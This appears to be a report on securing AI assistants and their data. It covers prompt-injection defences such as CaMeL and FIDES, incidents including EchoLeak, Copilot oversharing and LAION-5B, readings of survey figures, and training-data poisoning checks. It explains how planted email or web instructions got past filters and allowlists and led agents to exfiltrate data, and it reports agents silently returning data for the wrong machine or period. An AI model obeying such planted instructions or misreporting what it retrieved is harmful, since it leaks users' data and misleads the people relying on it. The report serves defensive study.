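Some researchers instead conclude from the weakness of filters that developers should assume incoming content is malicious and build the system so that such content cannot trigger a sensitive action. Nobody can certify an email before it arrives, a filter that catches most attacks still lets some through, and attackers can adapt to any filter they can test. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this approach as abandoning the inspection of content in favour of provenance. The system classifies an input by its source, regardless of its wording, so if the approach works, nobody has to recognise malicious content. Asking a person to approve every risky step is a weaker alternative because people tire of confirmation requests and attackers can deceive them, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

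CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, implements this idea with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a request to tell Bob about a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the messages, and writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's email address in the messages, and send him "Meeting at 3pm".
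2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter records where the address came from and who may read it, then checks the company's rules before it sends anything.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole channel to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the program contains no forwarding step and the model cannot add one. The attacker can still make the model return the wrong address, so the interpreter needs rules about values as well as a fixed plan. For example, a rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted message.

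Ordinary access control decides who may open a file. Rules of this kind govern where the contents may go afterwards, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls information-flow control. In one version that Costa and colleagues describe, each piece of data carries the set of people allowed to read it, R. When an agent combines data a and b, the result may go only to people who are in both sets:

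R(result) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Software can apply this rule without analyzing what the summary says.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialised ones. Across five language models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate on their benchmark of planted instructions from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. They did not switch on any rules about values, so this result comes from the fixed plan alone. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

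Most of the security gain came from older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading these low rates as immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded at least once against every frontier model it covered. For a company with a recent model, the main reason to use CaMeL is therefore its guarantee against attacks that are not in the benchmark, and the company has to decide whether that guarantee is worth completing fewer tasks.

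Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for an extra step becomes clear only when the agent reads a result. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that other tasks are impossible under this design because the untrusted data contain the instructions. For example, an agent asked to complete everything on a to-do list cannot plan the work without reading the list.

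The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In one case, a coordinating agent copied text from a web page into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction planted on the page, and sent a malicious link. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped all such attacks by passing data and instructions between agents separately, which reduced performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Protecting each agent is not enough if the labels disappear when agents exchange messages. Flaws in the interpreter can also weaken the guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies cases where CaMeL leaves a value marked as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data.

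Costa and colleagues built a similar system at Microsoft called FIDES, which hides data from the planning model only when reading the data would restrict what the agent may do next. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of planted instructions, when suitable rules were in force, but every system they tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks when the rules were switched off. The hiding mechanism alone reduced usefulness by 6.3 per cent. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules when both used GPT-4o, so careful design can recover some of the usefulness lost to strict rules.

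### False answers and wrong permissions

An assistant can still give a false answer when its actions are limited. An employee's question about the hotel limit triggers no sensitive action, so if the top passage comes from a forged policy, CaMeL will carry out its plan correctly and report the wrong figure. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a related failure without any attacker. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The coordinating agent's plan was already fixed, so it could proceed without detecting the substitution.

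These designs also do not correct oversharing. If someone has shared the salary list with the whole company, its label will allow every employee to read it, and the interpreter will enforce that label.

The labels for trust have the same weakness. In Costa and colleagues' examples, results from a public web search are labeled untrusted, while results from a corporate database are labeled trusted. Yet Zou and colleagues' list of possible attackers includes an employee who plants texts in a company's private collection. If an employee planted the forged policy this way, it would be labeled trusted. A company could label all its internal files untrusted instead, but the agent could then do much less with them. Containment therefore depends on a data gate to check where the files came from and who may read them. Containment is still needed after that check, because the gate cannot examine email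 that has not yet arrived.

### Checks before release and at every request

A check before release covers only the files, permissions and test attacks that exist by then. Rules that depend on who is asking, the latest version of a file or a newly arrived message have to be enforced while the system runs. *CaMeLoT* shows that some rules can still be checked early, by examining the agent's plan before any tool runs. For example, it rejects a plan that would disconnect a computer without the required approval. But the agent writes a new plan for each request, so this check can't be done before release, and rules that depend on actual values can't be checked until those values are known.

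| Property | Before release | While the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Indexed files match the approved versions | The index accepts new or changed files only after a check |
| Read access | No confidential file is open to the wrong group | Everyone who will see the answer may read each passage used |
| Stored vectors | Access and deletion rules match those for the text | The database applies those rules to each query and deletion |
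| Planted instructions | Known attacks fail in tests | Software checks each sensitive action against the origin of its data |
| Agent memory | The starting memory contains only approved entries | Each new entry keeps the label of its source |
| True answers | File owners have confirmed the passages retrieved for important questions | The answer names its sources so that the reader can check them |

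Correctness is the hardest property to guarantee. Software can check a document's hash or its list of permitted readers on every request, but it has no comparable test for whether a travel policy is correct. The company depends on the document's owner to confirm that, and must ask again whenever the document changes.

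## Incidents and surveys: how data controls fail in use

Experiments test only the attacks and documents that researchers choose. In working systems, data controls also fail because of old sharing links, coding errors and exceptions for senior staff, which benchmarks seldom include. Reports of these failures help show what a data gate has to check. They are less useful for judging harm, because in several of the best-known cases researchers found the fault before anyone is known to have exploited it.

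The table sorts the failures into six types, with one case for each.

| What failed | Data involved | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions were too wide | Retrieval data | Copilot and internal company files, 2026 |
| Software did not enforce a rule | Retrieval data | Copilot Chat and confidential emails, 2026 |
| Retrieved material contained hostile instructions | Input and retrieval data | EchoLeak, 2025 |
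| Nobody had vetted the training data adequately | Training data | LAION-5B, 2023 |
| A data store was open to outsiders | Logs of users' input | DeepSeek, 2025 |
| An employee put confidential files into a public chatbot | Input data | The US cybersecurity agency CISA, 2025 |

### Permissions that are too wide

A viral example of oversharing from December 2026 is a fictional TikTok sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, as saying his company has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. The article names no company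 where this happened. Zenity sells software that monitors AI agents, so Bargury has a commercial reason to consider the problem common.

Oversharing is a well-documented mechanism, which Microsoft itself describes and calls one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. The resulting harm is not well documented, but the lack of named victims is only weak evidence that leaks are rare. A company has little reason to announce that an employee has read a confidential redundancy plan, and the employee may not mention it either.

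A check of permissions before release could have caught Brenda's file. The words "Don't Share" in its name were only a request for discretion and didn't restrict who could open it. A report of everything open to the whole company would have listed the file, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise it as sensitive among thousands of harmless ones.

An access review done before the company had an AI assistant may no longer be good enough. Bargury argues that permission systems relied partly on the effort of finding a badly protected file, and that an agent removes this effort. A reviewer might once have reasonably tolerated loose permissions on an obscure folder. The same permissions now carry more risk, so the company should repeat the review with a stricter pass criterion.

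Bargury doubts that restricting access can be enough. In remarks reproduced in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He advises companies to assume that agents will find the data, detect when this happens and react quickly. His argument is most persuasive for agents that work on an employee's own computer, where they may come across data that nobody meant to connect. It is weaker for the shared sites that Copilot searches, because administrators can list those sites and correct their permissions, and because detection comes too late once an employee has read a redundancy plan.

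### A rule that Copilot Chat did not enforce

In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though customers had set up data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep such emails out of the assistant. DLP rules block the processing or sending of sensitive data. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes seem to have been unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). The article quotes an advisory in which Microsoft blames "a code issue".

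Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. Fox News reports that the problem began on 21 January, whereas TechRadar reports that it was discovered that day. If TechRadar is right, the fault could be older. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations were affected.

Microsoft told Fox News that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because the emails were in the users' own folders. NHS England, part of the British health service, was one of the organisations that posted a notice about the fault. The NHS told the BBC that any processed emails were accessible only to their authors and that the fault had not exposed patient data (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

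Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is harder to accept because the customers' rule was meant to keep labelled text out of Copilot whoever asked for it, and Copilot processed the text anyway. The control failed, but there is no confirmed case of anyone reading something they shouldn't have. Customers had a reason to want the stricter rule, since an employee could, for example, paste a summary into a document without a label, where colleagues could read what the original label was supposed to protect. None of the reports describes this happening.

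A tester could have found the fault simply by saving a labelled email in every mail folder and asking Copilot to summarise each one. Testing only the inbox would probably have missed it. Microsoft updates Copilot's code itself, so an update can introduce a fault long after a customer has completed its release checks. Because the customer often can't tell when the code has changed, it needs to repeat the test on a schedule.

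### Hostile instructions in an email

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. An outside attacker could email the victim hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it would gather other data the victim could access and put them into a web request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click anything.

Microsoft already had several defences against this kind of attack, but the researchers found a way past all of them. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the email evaded a filter for planted instructions, and its links evaded the software meant to remove them. The outgoing request then passed a check against a list of approved web domains, because it went through a Microsoft service that fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

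There is no confirmed harm to customers. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the problem and that customers were unaffected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could do with the flaw, so they are not evidence that anyone exploited it.

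A customer could not have prevented EchoLeak by checking its own files before release, because the malicious email would have arrived afterwards. Microsoft had a better chance, since its testers could have checked whether text from an outside email could influence any outgoing request, not only whether the filter recognised known attacks. They would also have needed to check what each approved domain can do, because an address that belongs to a trusted company can still pass data on to somebody else.

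Researchers continue to find flaws with similar consequences. ShadowLeak, which also involved a malicious email, made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so an employer that monitored only its own computers and network might have seen nothing. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes a newer flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. Like the reports on EchoLeak, this article shows only that theft was possible.

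### Illegal images in a training collection

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, published in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries he suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

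LAION withdrew the collection that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the original entries with lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, some of which had probably stopped working by then.

Copying sexual abuse images of children harms the children in them, regardless of how any model behaves, and is a crime in many countries. A developer who downloaded the full collection could have copied some without knowing. Their effect on the trained models is less clear. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but a model can also produce abusive images by combining what it learned separately about children and about adult sexual content.

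A check before publication could have caught much of this material. Child-protection organisations have long kept hashes of known abuse images, and the comparison that LAION made against them in 2024 was technically possible in 2022. Reviewing a random sample would have been impractical. Only about one link in 2.6 million was removed, so reviewers would have needed a sample of about 7.8 million images for a 95 per cent chance of including even one of those removed. However, hash comparison finds only images that somebody has already identified.

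Withdrawing the list did not delete the copies developers had already downloaded or undo the images' influence on models they had already trained. Developers who use the cleaned list still have to check the files they download, because its links can lead to expired domains like those Carlini and colleagues studied.

### An open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is not publicly known whether anyone else had read the logs. Wiz sells tools for finding exposed databases, but it supported its claim with a specific example.

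Someone with no knowledge of AI could have found the database by running an ordinary security scan from outside DeepSeek's network. An inspection of the company's training data would have missed it. Logs accumulate only when people use a system, so checking the data that exist before release won't reveal a problem with a database that will later hold thousands of private conversations. The release condition therefore has to cover every place where the system will store data, including those that are still empty.

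### Confidential files in a public chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were not classified, but the marking means they were sensitive and not intended for release. CISA's monitoring systems raised several alerts in August, and the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, began a review of the damage. TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT*, which relies on reporting by Politico, says the review's conclusions are unclear. The files are confirmed to have reached an outside company, but nobody has shown publicly that their contents spread further.

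CISA had helped write the NSA guidance on AI data security, which appeared in the same month that Gottumukkala joined CISA. The department also blocked ChatGPT for most employees, and Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use it. CISA said that his use was limited, temporary and under established conditions, according to Techzine's *Director of cybersecurity service uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*.

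The exception was a change of scope because it gave a new user access to a system outside the department's control. A data gate could have made that access depend on a working DLP rule that blocked marked files from leaving. CISA's systems evidently flagged the uploads, but an alert cannot retrieve a document that has already been uploaded. The block would also have had to apply to the head of the agency, and somebody would have needed the authority to refuse him an exemption.

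### Why incidents cannot give rates

These six cases do not show which type of failure is most common, or how often any of them occurs. Suppose that N organisations use a system, that each has a probability p of suffering a certain failure in a year, and that a share d of the failures becomes public. The expected number of public reports is then

R = N × p × d

A list of incidents shows only how many failures were reported. If that number doubles, there may be more failures, more users or more people looking for failures. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the Copilot Chat fault affected, even though it is clear what went wrong.

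The share that becomes public also differs between types of failure. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one leak through overly wide permissions and one leak in 500 becomes public, while researchers find four flaws in software products and publish all four. The list would contain two permission leaks and four software flaws, although the leaks were 250 times as common. Software flaws are more likely to reach the news because the researchers who find them usually want to publish them, while a company that leaks its salary list to its own staff would prefer to keep the leak private.

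Copilot appears in half of the cases above. It is widely used, and security researchers and journalists watch it closely, so its share of the cases does not show that it is less safe than rival assistants.

Counting articles is less reliable than counting incidents because several articles can rest on the same source. People Matters reports that "security researchers" have identified cases of agents revealing sensitive information, but it cites the Fortune article, in which only one executive directly claims to have seen such cases. A reader could easily mistake the two articles for independent evidence. Incident databases can also conflict with the evidence about harm. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) states that the Copilot Chat fault "led to privacy breaches", but Microsoft and the NHS deny that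 anyone gained improper access. Whether the fault counts as a breach depends on whether the term covers an assistant processing text it was supposed to skip.

A single case can still improve a check. For example, one confirmed failure in the Sent Items folder is enough reason to include that folder in the next test, even if such failures are rare.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys at least have a known number of respondents. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) summarises a survey about security in Microsoft 365, the office software that includes Copilot. IBM (2026) presents a study of organisations that had data breaches, and Gartner's *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025) combines a survey of data managers with a forecast about abandoned projects. All three companies sell products or advice for the problems they report.

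| | CoreView | IBM | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | 1,203 data management leaders |
| Date | Published July 2026 | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | July 2024 |
| Prominent result | 66% delayed or cancelled Copilot "over concerns AI could expose confidential SharePoint data" | More than 20% had a breach targeting AI models or applications | 63% lack the right data management practices for AI or are unsure whether they have them |
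| What the company sells | Software for managing Microsoft 365 and its permissions | Data security and identity products | Research and advice |

### Delayed Copilot deployments

CoreView's 66 per cent is about 184 of its 279 respondents. CoreView does not describe how it chose the respondents, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 5.6 percentage points, may not apply. Most respondents (86 per cent) work in the United States, and technology and software companies are the largest group. The 66 per cent figure also combines delays with cancellations, so a company that postponed Copilot for two weeks to fix some sharing links counts the same as one that abandoned it.

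Sources give the 73 per cent figure different meanings. CoreView reports in its release that 73 per cent "are concerned AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally", apparently as a share of all respondents. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, applies the figure to respondents whose organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot, and presents the concern as their reason for doing so. The first reading gives about 204 people and the second about 134, or 48 per cent of the whole sample.

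CoreView's release also gives 73 per cent as the share of senior executives who have delayed or cancelled Copilot. The version that CoreView distributed through EIN Presswire gives 75 per cent for the executives but still 73 per cent for the concern. The wording of both versions favours the first reading, but neither states the base, so quoting the concern figure as a share of the companies that delayed would be unjustified.

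Among managers, 60 per cent reported a delay or cancellation. CoreView's chief executive explains the difference between managers and executives by saying that senior leaders "can see exactly what AI will surface". Executives may also have more power to stop a deployment, or may come from different kinds of companies. The survey results do not distinguish between these explanations.

The most useful figure for data gates may be that 63 per cent of organisations defer or limit reviews of user access because they take too long. A further result is that 46 per cent struggle to get employees to complete them. If the 63 and 66 per cent are both shares of all respondents, the two groups must overlap by at least

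66 + 63 − 100 = 29 per cent

So at least 29 per cent of respondents would work at organisations that have held back Copilot and also put off or cut back the reviews that could make it safer. Delaying Copilot without reviewing permissions leaves those permissions unchanged. CoreView has an interest in making manual reviews look impractical, because its release promotes a product for finding and fixing SharePoint permissions, but the result is believable on its own.

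### Access controls in breached organisations

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Every organisation in the sample had experienced some kind of breach, and 21 per cent, or about 126, reported an AI-related one. About 116 of these lacked the controls. The figure does not mean that 92 per cent of all organisations lack them, or that a company without them has a 92 per cent chance of a breach.

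A comparison with the rest of the sample is more informative. Only 40 per cent of all the breached organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, the share without controls among organisations that had no AI-related breach would be

(0.60 − 0.21 × 0.92) / 0.79 ≈ 0.51

The comparison would then be 92 per cent against about 51 per cent, which is consistent with access controls preventing AI breaches. But the questions may not match, since an organisation can have some controls without having "proper" ones. People may also judge their controls more harshly after an attacker has got past them. And a company whose controls prevented every breach would not be in the sample.

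The proportion of breached organisations with an AI-related breach rose from 13 per cent in the previous edition, when 97 per cent of those affected lacked proper access controls, according to IBM (2025). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that each edition uses a new sample, matched to the previous one on certain characteristics, rather than following the same companies. Some of the increase may reflect companies using more AI.

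The two most common causes, at 27 per cent each, were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services. DeepSeek's open database is an example of the second. Both causes lie in the systems around the data, so a company that inspected all its documents but ignored those systems would remain exposed. IBM also puts the average cost of a prompt-injection incident at $5.89 million. Since no type of incident exceeded 27 per cent, that average comes from at most about 34 organisations, and a few expensive cases could skew it.

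IBM's study also measured how many breached organisations had a strict approval process for AI deployments, which is close to a release gate. Emerging Europe reports that 38 per cent did, down from 45 per cent a year earlier. The figures do not show whether approvers looked at the data. Over the same period, the share with incidents involving unapproved AI tools rose from 20 to 43 per cent, and data was lost or compromised in about half of these incidents. The uploads at CISA would probably not count as incidents of this kind, because Gottumukkala had permission.

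The Ponemon Institute, which carried out the research for IBM, acknowledges that its sample is not a statistical one, so margins of error do not apply, and that it did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differ from the rest. It also believes the sample favours organisations with more mature security programmes. Those organisations should have more controls than average, which would make missing controls look rarer than they are, but they may also be better at noticing breaches, which could make breaches look more common.

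### The forecast of abandoned projects

In February 2025, Gartner predicted that organisations would abandon 60 per cent of AI projects "unsupported by AI-ready data" through 2026. By AI-ready data, Gartner means data that are representative of the intended use, including its errors and unusual cases. People often repeat the forecast without limiting it to projects that lack such data. TechTarget's *AI data governance guidance that gets you to the finish line*, for example, presents it as a prediction that 60 per cent of AI projects will be abandoned by the end of 2026 because of inadequate data management.

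Gartner's announcement refers clients to a research note, *A Journey Guide to Delivering AI Success Through ‘AI-Ready’ Data*, which words the prediction differently again. In the note, Gartner predicts that organisations without an AI-ready data practice will see "over 60%" of their AI projects miss agreed performance targets and be abandoned. This version depends on the organisation's practice rather than the individual project's data. Gartner calls the prediction a "strategic planning assumption", and a notice on the page says that its research publications are opinions and that readers should not treat them as statements of fact. The database company SingleStore offers the note to anyone who fills in a contact form, so the note also serves as advertising for the company, which sells data products.

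Gartner's 60 per cent abandonment figure applies only to projects without AI-ready data, and omitting that condition makes a large difference. If 63 per cent of projects lacked such data, a figure borrowed from Gartner's survey, and organisations abandoned 60 per cent of those, that would be about 38 per cent of all projects, plus any with good data that fail for other reasons. Even this estimate is shaky, because the survey's 63 per cent counts organisations, not projects, and includes people who were unsure. The survey asked about data practices, and Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at 60 per cent.

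Gartner also gives no forecast for projects that do have AI-ready data. If organisations abandoned 60 per cent of those as well, better data would make no difference. A second prediction in the note is that organisations will abandon 30 per cent of generative AI projects after an initial trial. The four possible causes listed are poor data quality, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. TechTarget reports an expected failure rate of 80 per cent for generative AI projects by 2027 but names no source.

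In a later survey of 353 data, analytics and AI leaders, Gartner (2026) found that organisations reporting successful AI initiatives invest up to four times as much of their revenue in areas such as data quality and governance as those with poor results. This association between spending and self-reported success does not test the forecast, and successful companies may invest more because they can afford to.

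The number of abandoned projects is a poor measure of whether data gates are worthwhile, because it includes projects that a gate was right to stop, such as one that would have leaked salary data.

### Concern and exposure

CoreView's 73 per cent is the share of respondents who worry about sensitive information surfacing, not the share of confidential files that the wrong people can open. Worry is a poor measure of exposure, because a security manager who has never checked a badly overshared site may be calm about it, while one who has just cleaned up may be very worried. CoreView found that 48 per cent of those delaying Copilot were highly concerned about anonymous SharePoint links, which can let people open a file without signing in, compared with 14 per cent of those who had deployed it. The organisations that went ahead may have removed such links first, had fewer to begin with, or paid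 less attention to them.

Self-assessments can also be unreliable. In the same survey, 62 per cent of respondents rated their Microsoft 365 security as "established" or "advanced", but 54 per cent of those organisations lacked at least one control that CoreView considers basic. One such control is multi-factor authentication for administrators, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Fifty-five per cent of respondents reported fully enforcing it.

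Actual account settings look worse than the survey answers. In a separate analysis of 1.6 million Microsoft 365 users, CoreView found that 87 per cent of organisations had some administrators without multi-factor authentication. That would leave 13 per cent with complete coverage, compared with 55 per cent in the survey. Overconfidence may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of organisations differ. But a company deciding whether to release an assistant should check the settings in its own systems, as CoreView did, rather than rely on survey answers.

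Counts of behaviour can mislead as well if they lack a denominator. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93 per cent increase in employees attempting to upload sensitive data to AI tools. If total use of these tools also rose by 93 per cent, each upload would be no more likely to contain sensitive data than before, although the number of possible leaks would still have almost doubled. A DLP rule may also have blocked some of the attempts. To find out how well its controls work, a company needs to know the share of attempted sensitive uploads that got through, including those its software failed to recognise.

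To measure oversharing at a company, reviewers could take a random sample of its files, decide which are confidential and who needs them, and check who else can open them. Repeating this at randomly chosen companies would give a rate for companies in general. Deciding who needs a file would still involve judgement, and companies with the worst permissions might be the least willing to take part.

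## How training-data checks are built into a pipeline

Suppose the company in the example decides to run its own helpdesk model. It downloads an open-weight model and plans to train it further on 40,000 past helpdesk answers and 10,000 sample conversations bought from a supplier. Before training starts, somebody has to approve an exact set of files, and the training job must load only those files. The order of the checks matters because some of them change the data.

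### From file list to training run

1. The company lists every file with its source, its licence and the date it arrived. A file with no known source goes no further.
2. Software computes a hash of each file as it arrived and adds it to the list.
3. Software verifies the supplier's signature on the bought conversations. This happens before anyone opens them, because some file formats can run code when a program loads them.
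4. A validation program checks the format and the metadata. For example, each helpdesk record might need a question, an answer, a date and an author.
5. The company removes duplicates.
6. Filters remove passwords, personal details and suspected poison.
7. Reviewers read a random sample, along with everything the filters were unsure about.
8. An approver who did not prepare the data records the decision and the test results, then signs a list of the final files and their hashes.
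9. The training job starts only if the data it is about to load match the signed list.

Steps 5 and 6 alter the files, so the hashes from step 2 no longer match them. The company keeps those hashes as a record of what arrived and computes new ones for the cleaned files just before approval. It also needs a log that connects each cleaned file to its original. Under the NSA guidance, whoever revises the data signs the revision, so the log can also record who made each change.

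A hash finds only exact duplicates. To catch near-duplicates, such as two replies that differ only in an employee's name, the agencies suggest fuzzy matching or clustering. Their main concern is that repeated texts distort what a model learns, but removing duplicates also helps with security, since an answer an attacker pasted in 300 times is reduced to one example. Deduplication does little against poisoned examples that are each worded differently. A developer who trusts a web page's content because many sites carry it has to count the copies before deleting them.

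Reading a sample is much more useful here than for a web-scale corpus. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in some of Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. If 50 of the company's 50,000 records are poisoned, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Reading that sample would take 25 hours at 30 seconds per record. Reading all 50,000 would take about 417 hours, which is expensive but possible.

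The last two steps come down to a short rule:

```
approved = read_signed_list()
data     = make_read_only_copy(training_folder)

if signature_is_valid(approved) and hashes(data) == approved.hashes:
    start_training(data)
else:
    block_training()
    keep_copy_for_audit(data)
    alert(approver)      # a new approval is needed before another attempt
```

The comparison fails if any file is missing or has been changed or added. Working from a read-only copy prevents an attacker from swapping a file after the check but before the job reads it. The rule should also run in the system that allocates computing time, because an engineer in a hurry can delete it from the training script.

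Hashing takes little compute, even for very large collections. Ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 terabytes, which a processor hashing one gigabyte a second would finish in about 11 hours, and the work can be split among many processors. Most of the effort goes into deciding whether to approve the files.

Reinforcement learning fits this rule less well because the model produces much of its own training material during the run. It attempts tasks, and a grading program rewards the successful attempts. A developer can approve the tasks and graders in advance, but can only log the attempts as they appear.

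### What a hash and a signature prove

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. For a file containing only the five letters "hello", it produces a code, or hash, that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the hash begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the file is the one somebody hashed earlier.

A matching hash does not show who computed the original. An attacker who can replace a dataset on the supplier's website can probably replace the hash printed beside it too. A digital signature lets the buyer detect this. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. The buyer has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker does not control.

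Hashes and signatures reveal changes made to a dataset after it is signed, but they cannot detect poisoned data that was already in it. Suppose one of the supplier's writers slips 50 poisoned conversations into the dataset on Monday, and the supplier signs it on Tuesday. Every later check will pass because the files match what the supplier signed. Verification would fail if an outsider added the same conversations on Wednesday. The same limit applies to content credentials, which are signed metadata that record where a photograph or other media file came from and who edited it. The agencies recommend them but note that they cannot establish whether the content is true.

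### Validation libraries, bills of materials and model signing

A data validation library, such as Google's open-source TensorFlow Data Validation, automates step 4. This library computes statistics for a dataset and compares them with a schema, a description of the fields, types and values that the data should contain. It can report a missing field or an unknown category, but the company's own software then has to stop the pipeline. A helpdesk answer that gives employees a false web address for resetting their passwords would still pass if every field matched the schema.

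A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, also allow dataset entries, which can include a supplier, a licence and hashes. A release tool could reject any model with a dataset that has no entry or is on a list of known bad datasets. Sharif, in a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that the two formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a file is the one listed, but not that the developer trained on that file or listed everything it used.

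Model signing protects the finished model. The main open project comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies (Maruseac, 2025). The tool writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model, and the developer signs the manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). To verify a model, the user supplies the signature and the signer's expected identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0. The project also accepts ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates, although only the signer vouches for the identity in a self-signed certificate.

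OpenSSF recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature at three later points: when someone uploads the model to a public collection, when a developer selects it for an application, and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model. The company's helpdesk project is at the third point. A valid signature would rule out changes made to the model after signing, but the original developer could have trained it on poisoned text and signed it in good faith.

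Signing datasets is a newer aim, which OpenSSF described as a later extension. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed recording the hashes of models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. As Red Hat describes it, a manifest can already include information about the dataset, but the signature proves only that the developer provided that information.

| Control | What it can block | What it lets through |
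|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | A changed, missing or added file | Poison present when the hash was computed |
| Supplier's signature | Data altered since signing or signed by someone else | Poison that the supplier signed |
| Validation library | Missing fields, wrong types, impossible values | A false record in the right format |
| Dataset entry in a bill of materials | An unlisted source, an unsuitable licence, a known bad dataset | A dataset that the supplier left out |
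| Model signature | A substituted or altered model | A genuine model trained on poisoned data |

### What a buyer can learn about undisclosed data

A company that buys a finished model usually cannot run any of the first four controls on the pretraining data. If it downloads the model, it can verify the signature. If it rents access over the internet, it has no model files to hash and depends on documents and its own tests of the model's behaviour.

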